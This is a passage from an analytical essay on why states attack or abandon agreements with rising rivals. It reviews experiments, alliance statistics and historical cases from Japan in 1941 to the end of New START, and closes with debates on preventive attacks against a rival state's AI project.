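Most of the laboratory players were students, and the survey respondents were members of the public who used one website. Tingley sees no clear reason why leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way, but leaders have advisers, rivals at home and far more to lose. Abbink and colleagues concede that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, since high stakes could make people more careful or more afraid of waiting.

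The players' limited choices are a bigger limitation for studying early exit. In the laboratory games, a declining player can accept an offer or fight for the whole prize, and a fight ends the rivalry. Leaving an agreement does not end the rivalry, and a party can often wait another year to leave, whereas the player in Nanjing had only one chance to fight from a strong position. The games also have no restart lag, and the players know the odds before and after the shift in power.

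The power shift in these games also happens regardless of how the players divide the pie. Abbink and colleagues suggest a version in which a player's gains make it stronger later, and they expect this to produce more war. That version would be closer to the third fishing town, which pays for new boats with the profits from its catch.

None of these experiments lets members leave a pact while an outsider grows. A simple version would have three players. Two would form a pact and earn money in each round by not growing. The third would stay outside the pact, growing each round in some groups and staying the same size in others. Either member could leave at any time but would have to wait a round before growing again. If members left earlier only when the outsider was growing, the experiment would support the idea that an outsider's growth drives early exit. If they left equally early in both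 cases, distrust of the other member would be a more likely cause.

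## Statistical studies of wars and broken alliances

The players in the laboratory knew exactly when power would shift and by how much, but researchers who study real wars have to infer what leaders expected from records that show only how power actually changed. Suppose a government expects a neighbor's chance of winning a war to double within five years, and attacks to prevent this. If the attack succeeds, the neighbor stays weak and the records show no power shift. A researcher who counts the wars that broke out during large shifts would miss this one, even though the theory predicts it.

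Early exit raises the same problem. If the two fishing towns drop their cap in time to keep up with the third, the gap they feared will never appear. Conversely, the records sometimes show a state growing quickly when nobody had foreseen it, and that growth cannot explain what a rival did beforehand.

### Measuring what leaders expected

Many studies measure power with the Composite Indicator of National Capabilities, which averages each state's share of the world total in six areas: military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. To compare two states, researchers usually divide one state's score by the sum of both. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Kenkel and Carroll found that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end, and they used machine learning to build a better measure. Because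 the indicator is based on quantities such as soldiers and steel, it would also be slow to reflect a lead in a new technology such as AI.

A poor measure of leaders' expectations can hide a real effect. Suppose leaders who expect a rival to grow stronger start a war in 4 percent of cases, and other leaders do so in 1 percent. Half of all leaders expect such growth, but the researcher's measure classifies only 60 percent of each group correctly. The leaders it classifies as expecting growth then start wars in 2.8 percent of cases, and the rest do so in 2.2 percent. With a few hundred cases, the researcher would probably conclude from this small difference that expectations do not matter.

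Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to measure expectations more directly. They built a statistical model to forecast states' power and used its forecasts instead of the power states later had. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war went up, another state was more likely to start a war against it, as the theory predicts. Using forecasts also avoids the problem that a preventive attack can stop the rise in power that prompted it, leaving no sign of that rise in later data.

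Leaders may still not have shared the researchers' forecasts. A government may have been more alarmed than the data justified, or its spies may have told it something the data left out. Wars are also so rare that even a large increase in risk can leave war unlikely. If two rivals had a 1-in-1,000 chance of going to war in a given year, tripling it would still leave them at peace in 997 years out of 1,000. The result is therefore compatible with states usually leaving rising rivals alone.

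Another approach is to look at what people said at the time. *The Geopolitical Threat Index* uses machine learning to track how threatening foreign states appear in newspaper articles. Such a measure can pick up fears that later proved unfounded, which records of steel production cannot. But governments may exaggerate a threat in public to win support for a policy they already want, and some of that exaggeration will end up in the newspapers.

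### How often fear of decline leads to war

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, examined how often states had a preventive motive when they went to war and whether it made war more likely. He found that the motive was often present but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Someone who looks only at wars will therefore find many declining states that had reason to fear a rival, and may overlook similar states that stayed at peace.

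Lemke's result counts against the idea that fear of decline is generally enough to cause a war. It counts less against the bargaining model, in which a declining state can have a preventive motive and still accept a good offer. Krainin and his coauthors added interest rates to this line of research, which may help explain which states can make such an offer. Bell and Johnson's more favorable result could reflect their better measure of expectations, but Lemke's study and theirs differ in too many ways to be sure.

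The type of government may also matter. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Schweller argued that declining authoritarian leaders had tended to choose preventive war but that no democracy had ever started one. The US invasion of Iraq in 2003 makes "never" hard to defend, though one exception does not refute the claim that democracies start preventive wars less often.

New alliances offer another test because a state that gains a powerful ally suddenly becomes much stronger, so its enemies should be tempted to attack before the treaty takes effect. Benson and Smith (2021) looked at wars between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence that states had done this. They argue that the conditions that make such an attack most attractive also make it unlikely. Even a large, sudden and foreseeable shift in power may therefore be a poor predictor of war.

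### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The political scientist Graham Allison and his colleagues at Harvard looked for cases since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. They found 16, of which 12 ended in war. Politicians and journalists often cite this count when discussing China and the United States.

Allison's team used historians' judgments to identify the cases instead of applying one measure of power to every pair of states. Critics object to the resulting list because historians write more about rivalries that ended in a great war than about those that faded away, which makes peaceful cases easier to miss. If the team had overlooked eight peaceful transitions, the share of cases that ended in war would fall from 12 of 16 to 12 of 24, or half. Even if the 16 cases were a random sample, which they are not, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in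 two to more than nine in ten.

The count is also weak evidence about preventive war in particular, because it includes wars that the rising side started. Japan, listed as a rising power, struck first against Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941. All 12 wars began before nuclear weapons existed. Neither of the two cases after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990, led to war between the rivals. This fits the model's prediction that more destructive wars are easier to avoid, though two cases are too few to establish it.

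Allison's list concentrates on rivals whose power was becoming roughly equal. Schub, in *Unfair Fights*, found that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal, and not especially likely as they approach equality. One reason is that a war against a much weaker rival is less expensive, and another is that people value a nearly certain victory more than its odds alone would justify. Both reasons apply while a state can still win easily, and they weaken as its rival catches up.

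Even if the danger of attack is greatest when the lead over a rival is large, it is doubtful that the same is true of early exit from an agreement. Leaving an agreement does not defeat a rival that has stayed out of it, as an attack might. A party bound by the agreement can also wait longer when its lead is large, so the danger of early exit may be greatest when the lead is small and shrinking.

### Why some wars last so long

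Commitment problems may influence how wars end more than how often they begin. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) classified wars between states over the past two centuries by how long they lasted and how quickly people died in them, counting a war as long if it lasted more than a year.

| Type of war | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | 43% | 2% | Falklands, Kosovo |
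| Short, high intensity | 29% | 3% | Persian Gulf, Soviet Union–Finland |
| Long, low intensity | 18% | 9% | Vietnam, France–Turkey |
| Long, high intensity | 10% | 86% | The world wars, Iran–Iraq |

Half of all wars end within about four months. To explain why a few last for years and do terrible damage, Weisiger used statistical tests and case studies to compare three causes of war: commitment problems, mistaken expectations about who would win, and leaders who pursue aims that their own people would reject. He found that commitment problems produce unusually long and deadly wars.

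When a war begins because the two sides disagree about their strength, fighting tends to resolve the disagreement. Each battle gives them evidence of who is stronger, and the side that was too optimistic lowers its demands. Leaders who fight against their people's interests also find it harder to continue as the losses become obvious. But a bloody battle doesn't reassure a state that is fighting because it fears its own decline. Such a state usually keeps fighting until it has prevented the decline or the decline has happened, and preventing it normally takes a very large victory.

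A preventive attack can also change what the other side wants. Weisiger describes cases in which a declining state attacked a rival that it wrongly believed to be hostile. The victim knew that it had no hostile plans, so it dismissed the attacker's explanation as an excuse and concluded that the attacker was aggressive by nature. It saw no value in an agreement with such an enemy and demanded unconditional surrender.

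If Weisiger is right, commitment problems could account for a small share of wars but most of the deaths. However, he compares only wars that happened, so his comparison cannot show how likely a power shift is to cause one. Hindsight may also bias the comparison, because a historian who knows that a war lasted six years may be quicker to find deep distrust behind it.

The argument implies that a party leaving an agreement because it expects a holdout to overtake it has no reason to return until the holdout stops growing, whereas one that left because it misjudged the holdout's strength might return once it learns more.

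### How alliances end

Alliances are also promises that no one enforces. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds examined whether states kept these promises when wars between 1816 and 1944 required them to act. They did so about 75 percent of the time. They were more likely to break them if a state's power or way of making policy had changed since the alliance was formed. Major powers and non-democracies also broke them more often.

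The 75 percent figure is probably not an exact measure of reliability. A state that no longer intended to help its ally may have left the alliance before any war began, so it had no promise to break when war came. But attackers may prefer victims whose allies look unreliable, in which case weak promises would be tested unusually often.

In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) tracked 304 alliances between two states, formed between 1816 and 1989, and recorded how each one ended.

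| What happened to the alliance | Number | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| A member violated or renounced it | 105 | 8.8 years |
| The members renegotiated their main obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
| It reached its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence to an outsider | 33 | 11.2 years |
| It was still in force in 2001, or a new treaty continued the same obligations | 44 | Not counted |

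About 34 percent of the alliances ended in violation and 25 percent in renegotiation. The violated alliances had lasted longer on average than those that ran to their scheduled end, so an alliance's age is a poor indicator of how reliable its members are.

Leeds and Savun used a competing-risks method to estimate what makes alliances more likely to end early. The method treats each kind of ending as a separate risk, because an alliance that ends in one way can no longer end in another. If Germany conquers Poland, for example, nobody can find out whether Poland would have abandoned Britain the following year. To study violation, Leeds and Savun followed each alliance year by year until a member violated it. If an alliance ended for another reason, they counted the years up to that point as years without a violation and then dropped it from the comparison.

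The method estimates the hazard, which is roughly the chance that an alliance that has survived until now will soon end in a particular way. It compares alliances of the same age, so it does not confuse the effects of a power shift with those of age. It assumes that the risks of different endings are independent of each other once the measured factors are taken into account. That assumption is questionable for violation and renegotiation, because a threat to leave can lead a partner to renegotiate.

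### The effect of a change in power

Leeds and Savun counted a change in power if either ally's share of world capabilities had risen or fallen by more than 10 percent since they signed. Such a change raised the hazard of an early end, through violation or renegotiation, by 88 percent. For an alliance with a 5 percent chance of ending early each year, the annual chance would rise to 9.4 percent, and the chance over ten years would rise from about 40 to 63 percent.

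The separate effects on violation and renegotiation follow from the coefficients in their manuscript.

| Change since the alliance began | Any early end | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's power changed by more than 10 percent | +88% | +154% | +30% (could be chance) |
| A member's political institutions changed | +53% | +76% | +15% (could be chance) |
| The outside threat to a member fell by more than 30 percent | +62% | +37% (could be chance) | +67% (weak evidence) |
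| A member formed a new outside alliance | +226% | +119% | +520% |

These estimates are imprecise. The figure of 88 percent is compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about 18 to 200 percent. The difference between 154 and 30 percent could be due to chance, so it does not establish that a power shift makes allies break their promises but not renegotiate them. Other cutoffs between 5 and 30 percent led to the same overall conclusion as the cutoff of 10 percent. The published article, *Terminating Alliances* (2007), also found that alliances are more likely to end in opportunistic violation after a member's power changes.

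The largest number in the table is probably the least informative, because it is unclear which event causes the other. A state may drop an old ally because it has found a new one, or it may look for a new ally because it has already decided to drop the old one. Leeds and Savun make this point themselves.

Domestic politics offers a competing explanation for many broken agreements. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* studied alliances between 1919 and 2001 and found that when the groups in society supporting a non-democratic government changed, that country's alliances were more likely to end early. Such a change made no difference in democracies.

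### Why alliances are an imperfect comparison

An outsider's growth gives allies more reason to stay together, because an alliance combines its members' strength, but it gives parties to an agreement on restraint a reason to leave, because the agreement limits their strength. The two fishing towns promised to limit their boats, so the third town's new fleet gives them a reason to leave the agreement. If they had promised to defend each other's boats, the new fleet would give them more reason to stay together. Leeds and Savun's results fit the point about alliances, since alliances were more likely to end early when the outside threat fell, although the evidence for this depended on how large a fall they required.

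The measure of power does not distinguish gains from losses. A state that becomes stronger may no longer need its ally, and a state that becomes weaker may no longer be worth defending. Both are good reasons to end an alliance, even if no member fears the future. The data also do not identify which member was responsible for the break, because former allies usually blame each other. The finding that power shifts predict broken alliances therefore does not show that the declining side leaves first.

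An outsider's growth affects the measure only indirectly. Each state's score is its share of the world total, so when one state's share rises, the others' shares must fall. If an outsider went from 10 to 20 percent of the total and all other states kept the same proportions among themselves, each of them would lose about 11 percent of its share. Leeds and Savun would then record a change in power for every alliance among those states, even if neither member had changed. Some of the effect they found may come from such cases, but their estimate does not separate them from cases in which a member itself grew or shrank.

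Another problem is that Leeds and Savun compare power in a given year with power at signing, so they measure shifts that have already happened and cannot distinguish early exit from a reaction to those shifts. A study of arms limits could separate the two by recording how strong each member expected outsiders to become, for instance from old intelligence estimates, and checking whether members left before the outsiders grew stronger.

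Leeds and Savun also left out agreements among more than two states, as well as pacts that contain only a promise not to attack. They reasoned that these nonaggression pacts require no active coordination and probably end for different reasons. Leaving them out suits a study of military cooperation, but nonaggression pacts are closer to an agreement on restraint than promises to send troops are.

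Leeds and Savun's results on how states design alliances may carry over better. Alliances that also covered matters such as trade had a 62 percent lower hazard of violation, probably because a member that broke the military promise risked losing the other benefits too. Setting a fixed term or conditions for ending the alliance raised the hazard of renegotiation by 168 percent and had no clear effect on violation. This resembles the flexible wage contract, where changing the terms keeps the parties together. Formal ratification did not make violation measurably less likely, and close military coordination in peacetime was associated with more violations. Leeds and Savun suspect that such ambitious plans sometimes collapse in disputes over how to carry them out.

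Leeds and Savun could not separate the effect of a treaty's terms from the circumstances that led governments to choose them. Governments that already get along well, for example, may be the ones that include trade in their treaties. These findings therefore do not prove that adding a trade clause or an expiry date would make an agreement last.

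## Historical cases of states facing a fast-rising rival

Meeting minutes and declassified memos can show what leaders expected a rival to become and which options they rejected. Because governments sometimes exaggerate threats in public, it helps to compare officials' public and private statements and to ask whether fear of the rival explains when the state acted.

Only two of the five cases below involve giving up an agreement, and only in the last was the growing rival outside it.

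### Japan in 1941

In July 1940 the US Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 percent. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to have about 70 percent of American strength at the end of 1941, 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. They thought they needed at least roughly 70 percent to defend the western Pacific.

Japan's leaders had even less time because of oil. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and sales stopped in August 1941, after Japan occupied southern Indochina and Washington froze Japanese assets. Admiral Nagano, chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the reserves would last two years, or eighteen months in a war.

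Japan's leaders had alternatives to war, and in November 1941 they offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States sold them oil again. The United States also wanted them out of China, but the Japanese army refused to give up a war it had been fighting since 1937. Even a deal on oil would have left Japan with a commitment problem, because the United States could have stopped selling again in 1944, when it expected to have more than three times Japan's naval strength.

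The minutes of a meeting on November 1 show officials arguing about this. The finance minister, Kaya, asked whether the navy could win if the American fleet attacked in three years' time. Nagano replied that nobody knew. He put the chance of such an attack at about even, and Kaya doubted it would come at all. Nagano still thought it would be easier to fight now than later. He knew this was a gamble, because he was confident only about the first two years of a war.

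In the minutes, Nagano was more worried about Japan being weak later than about it being attacked, which is the reasoning Quek looked for in Japan's decision. Japan had been a rising power for decades, but by 1941 it was declining relative to the United States.

The competing explanation is that Japan's leaders wanted an empire. The United States imposed the embargo in response to their expansion, and they could have avoided it by staying out of Indochina. Fear of decline better explains why they attacked in December 1941 than why they faced a choice between war and retreat.

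### The United States and China's first bomb

President Kennedy worried that China would acquire nuclear weapons. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American military planners studied options ranging from sabotage and blockade to air attack.

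Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most skeptical analysis. He expected China's nuclear force to stay small for years and its leaders to be cautious with it. The United States, by comparison, had nearly 30,000 warheads. He estimated that bombing the known facilities would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, and American intelligence might not have found every facility. He thought the danger did not justify great political damage or a high risk of war.

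On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than start an unprovoked attack. They left open the possibility of bombing the facilities if the two countries began fighting for some other reason. They also suggested sounding out the Soviets again, but this attempt, like earlier ones, produced no result. China tested its first bomb on October 16. Johnson then promised support to countries without nuclear weapons that faced nuclear blackmail, which reduced what China could gain from its new weapon.

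The test came only a month after the meeting, so a distant threat does not explain why the advisers waited. But China was still far from having a usable force after the test, and it did not deploy missiles that could reach most of the continental United States until the 1980s. The shift in power was sudden and, once it had happened, irreversible, but for a long time it was small compared with the losses a war would bring.

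Johnson had other reasons not to attack. He was running for president as the more restrained candidate, and the conflict in Vietnam was growing. The intelligence was also poor. In August analysts had doubted that China would test before the end of the year, and they were surprised to learn that the bomb used enriched uranium instead of plutonium. With so many gaps, they could hardly have promised the president that an attack would work.

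### Iraq in 2003

An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and would probably have a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within about a year if it could buy the nuclear material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed that the evidence showed a full program. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended the program in 1991. Saddam Hussein had hoped to revive his weapons programs once sanctions ended, and he had left his rivals unsure whether he had such weapons, partly to deter Iran.

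Debs and Monteiro use the Iraq War to illustrate their model of hidden weapons programs, in which a state may attack without proof that its rival is arming. The United States could not rule out that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons, expected a nuclear Iraq to be very harmful, and expected relatively small losses from an invasion. It did not attack North Korea, which was closer to having nuclear weapons than Iraq was and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A war there would have put Seoul at risk.

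The timing fits less well. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on March 7, 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Iraq was not expected to have a bomb before 2007 unless it could import the material, so a few more months of inspections would have carried little risk. Supporters of the war replied that Iraq had admitted the inspectors only because of the American troops on its borders, who could not stay there indefinitely.

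Another explanation is that the United States wanted regime change, which had been its official policy since 1998, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, made it easier to win support for a war. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service told colleagues after a visit to Washington that officials there were fitting the intelligence to the policy. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, later said that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the reason for war because everyone could agree on it. Some officials probably did fear what Iraq might become, but they presented that future as much more certain than their evidence allowed.

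### Iran from the 2015 deal to the wars of 2025 and 2026

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The main limits on its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were due to expire after about ten years, and those on its uranium stock and level of enrichment after fifteen. President Obama said that by years 13 to 15, Iran might need almost no time to produce material for a bomb. Critics argued that the deal rewarded Iran for waiting until the limits expired, when it would be free to become dangerous.

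President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and called its expiry dates unacceptable. Iran was a party to the deal rather than an outsider, so the fear was that a partner would become stronger and demand new terms. But leaving gave up the limits on Iran at least seven years before the first important ones expired. Critics of the deal had one good argument for not waiting, which was that sanctions relief was making Iran richer and foreign investment there would make sanctions harder to bring back.

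In *No Losers*, Perkovich points out that Iran was complying when the United States left the nuclear deal, and he attributes the decision to Trump's hatred of Obama and a mistaken belief that he could force Iran into a better deal. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The exit therefore brought forward the shift that the critics had feared.

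Britain, France and Germany faced the same deadlines but stayed in the deal. In August 2025 they triggered its procedure for restoring United Nations sanctions, about two months before they would have lost the power to do so. By then Iran had been breaking the deal's limits for years. A state has a much better reason to use such a power when it is about to expire than when it will last seven more years.

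Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Prime Minister Netanyahu said that Iran could have a bomb within months or a year. In March, American intelligence agencies had reported that Iran was not building one, and American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet on June 15. Israel also had a temporary military advantage, because it had damaged Iran's air defenses in 2024 and badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah. A temporary advantage can explain the timing of an attack even if the threat is growing slowly.

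The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. But *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since then or explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium. *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (Al-Monitor, 2026) puts the stock at 440 kilograms, enough for as many as 11 bombs after further enrichment. Iran's rivals are therefore less certain about its program than they were before the strikes.

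On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, according to *Timeline* (2026), a chronology by China's state news agency, Xinhua. A ceasefire followed in April. An interim agreement in June was supposed to lead to nuclear talks but soon collapsed. The two sides were exchanging fire again by early July, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026).

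Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) reported on December 1 that the United States and Iran were still deadlocked, above all over the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route for much of the Gulf's oil. On December 5, Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) outlined a staged exchange that Qatar had proposed. The United States would lift its naval blockade and release some frozen Iranian money. Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites and then reopen the strait, and nuclear negotiations would start after that. Iran was still studying the plan, and the White House had not responded.

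Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported. Iran could not quickly get the uranium back, but the United States could restore its sanctions or blockade within days, so Iran has its own reason to doubt that a deal would last.

### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. China never joined. Cook (2026), in *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and cites a Pentagon forecast of more than 1,000 by 2030. Of the five cases, this one is most like the fishing towns example, because two parties accepted limits while a third stayed out and kept building.

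American officials described it in much the same way. The day before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was impossible without China. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) quotes and criticizes his remarks. The day after the treaty expired, DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, called China's buildup, which no treaty limits, "the crux of the problem" and accused China of using American and Russian restraint as an opportunity to expand (*Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, 2026).

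China was therefore a central reason in the official American account, but DiNanno gave several others. Russia has thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons that the treaty did not cover, and it has tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo that also fell outside the limits. He accused Russia of repeatedly violating agreements. The treaty also allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. It expired on schedule, and neither country formally withdrew early.

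The United States had a way to keep New START's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but Washington never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). In January Trump also said he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with Rubio's statement a month later.

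A one-year freeze would not have let China catch up. If China added 100 warheads a year, roughly the pace the Pentagon forecast implies, it would reach 1,550 in about 2036. American planners would reply that they have to deter Russia and China together. The U.S. State Department's *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control* warns of two nuclear peers and argues that, because Russia stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, only the United States would have been restrained by keeping the limits. Russia had also ended inspections, which made it harder to verify that it would keep to its offer. But the United States could have accepted the offer, prepared to add warheads in the meantime, and dropped its informal promise at any time.

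More warheads might not help. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear arms control and disarmament after New START* cites a 2013 Pentagon finding that the United States could go a third below the treaty's limits and still deter any adversary. The paper argues that this is still true despite the growth of China's arsenal, and attributes the treaty's lapse to years of political neglect. Perkovich argues that American governments have sometimes asked China to join talks on terms they knew it would reject, because the offer helped win money for new weapons at home. He adds that China is expanding its arsenal partly so that its missiles could survive an American attack, so each side's buildup gives the other a reason to continue.

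Russia's complaints were about the West. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023, he accused NATO of trying to attack Russian nuclear facilities, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ready to Honor New START Limits for a Year After Expiration* (2025). Russia wants to include two countries from outside the treaty, Britain and France. After the treaty lapsed, a Russian envoy quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) blamed Washington's wish to use its spare nuclear capacity. DiNanno had mentioned that capacity as an option.

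A week after the treaty ended, Russia's foreign minister said his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia might be able to add warheads to its missiles faster if both sides began to do so. In that case, an exit meant to answer China's growth could leave the United States further behind Russia. On November 19 the three presidents met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that there were still no negotiations.

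The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with Russia in 2002, although Russia was complying. Perkovich explains that American officials wanted to build defenses against missiles that Iran, North Korea or other states outside the treaty might one day launch, though some simply believed in missile defense. This withdrawal is closer to early exit than the end of New START is, because the ABM Treaty would otherwise have continued indefinitely and North Korea did not test a missile with the range to reach the United States until 2017.

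DiNanno said the other withdrawal, from the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, was mainly a response to Russian cheating. It also shows that a restart lag can be long. More than six years later, he described American missiles of the formerly banned range as near deployment.

### What separated action from waiting

| Decision | Shift that leaders said they expected | Response | Main competing explanation |
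|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Fleet falls from 70 to 30 percent of American strength in three years, and oil runs out in two | Attack | Desire for an empire |
| United States and China, 1964 | First bomb within months, but a small force for years | Waited | Election, Vietnam and poor intelligence |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | A bomb by 2007–2009, or sooner with imported material | Attack | Regime change |
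| United States and Iran, 2018 | Limits expire between about 2025 and 2031 | Left the deal | Domestic politics and hope for a better deal |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | A bomb within months or a year | Attack | Temporary military advantage |
| United States and New START, 2026 | China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030 | Let the limits lapse | Russian weapons and political neglect |

The speed of a rival's rise does not explain these decisions well. Japan acted when power was shifting fast, but the United States let China test its first bomb in 1964, when the test was only weeks away, and left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, when the deal's main limits had years to run. Mistrust explains even less because it was present in every case, and the United States trusted Mao's China no more than it later trusted Iraq or Iran.

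Irreversibility explains these cases somewhat better. Japan could not replace the oil it was burning, and it is very hard to take a working nuclear arsenal away from a country that has one. But that concern applied to China in 1964 as much as to Iraq in 2003, and the United States attacked only Iraq. Irreversibility also does not explain the end of New START, since the United States could have kept the limits for a year and dropped them later.

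The decisions differ more clearly in how much harm leaders expected from acting and whether they thought it would work. American officials expected an attack on China to gain them a few years and risk a major war. In 2003 they expected a quick victory in Iraq, and in 2025 Israel had already weakened Iran's defenses. Japan is the exception, because its leaders knew war would be extremely destructive but considered retreat from China worse.

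Leaving an agreement has milder immediate consequences than attacking a rival, which may be why the United States gave up two sets of limits over threats more distant than the Chinese bomb it had tolerated in 1964. If so, parties bound by an agreement may leave it over fears that would never drive them to attack. The evidence for this is limited, because the United States took part in five of these six decisions and Trump was president for three of them. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect one country's politics or one president's preferences.

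Japan is the clearest case of stated fears being real reasons, because officials expressed them in private and the timing fits. Officials in Washington also had real fears in 1964, but concluded that these did not justify an attack. In 2003 fear and pretext were mixed. The expiry dates in the Iran deal were a real weakness but a poor reason to leave in 2018, when the limits still had most of their useful life ahead. China's buildup was more than an excuse for letting New START lapse, since it is real and American officials had raised it for years. But it does not explain why they passed up one more year of limits on Russia.

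## Arguments and models about a rival's coming AI advantage

None of the leaders in these historical cases expected a rival to become strong enough to ignore every other state for good. Some researchers think advanced AI could put a state in that position. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass it.

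AI already helps researchers build better AI, so a developer with slightly better systems might improve them faster and turn a small lead into a large one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe things a state could do with such a lead, such as design new weapons and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organization, told US senators that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon," according to The Washington Times (2025).

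A rival with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer fear retaliation, so it could break any earlier promise, including arms limits or borders it had accepted while it was weaker. If the rising side in the earlier war example were about to gain such an advantage, the declining side could get at most one more pie by waiting, so it would do better to fight even with a 7 percent chance of winning. That example assumes that war destroys only a fifth of the prize. If war destroyed 95 percent, as a nuclear war might, even certain victory would be worth no more than one more year of peace.

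Nuclear weapons are also a reason to doubt that AI could give anyone such an advantage. The holder would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to an acceptable level, which Patell and Guest say depends on many demanding technical conditions. Fearon wrote a chapter on this question for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report Fearon's view that a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that others expect spies to erode any lead quickly. Still, leaders act before a power shift on the basis of what they expect to happen, and they may be wrong.

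### Would states attack a rival's AI project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state trying to dominate AI alone would face sabotage by its rivals. They compared the situation to nuclear deterrence and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat of sabotage is supposed to discourage states from trying, so that rivals never have to carry it out. Hendrycks and his coauthors thought the leading AI powers were already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

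For the threat to work, a state has to notice in time that its rival is close to a decisive lead and be able to stop the project. The rival also has to believe that the state would do so despite the risk of war. As in the earlier model of secret weapons programs, poor information could lead a state to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quotes the four factors they considered:

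- the size, speed and other features of the expected power shift
- how well different preventive measures would work
- how much those measures would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or extreme demands from it, will come anyway

On this view, the danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

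Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. One possible reason is that a state with AGI would know the technology works and might be able to attack at less risk. This would fit Schub's finding that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Leaders have no experience with superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's program. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take a similar risk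 if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

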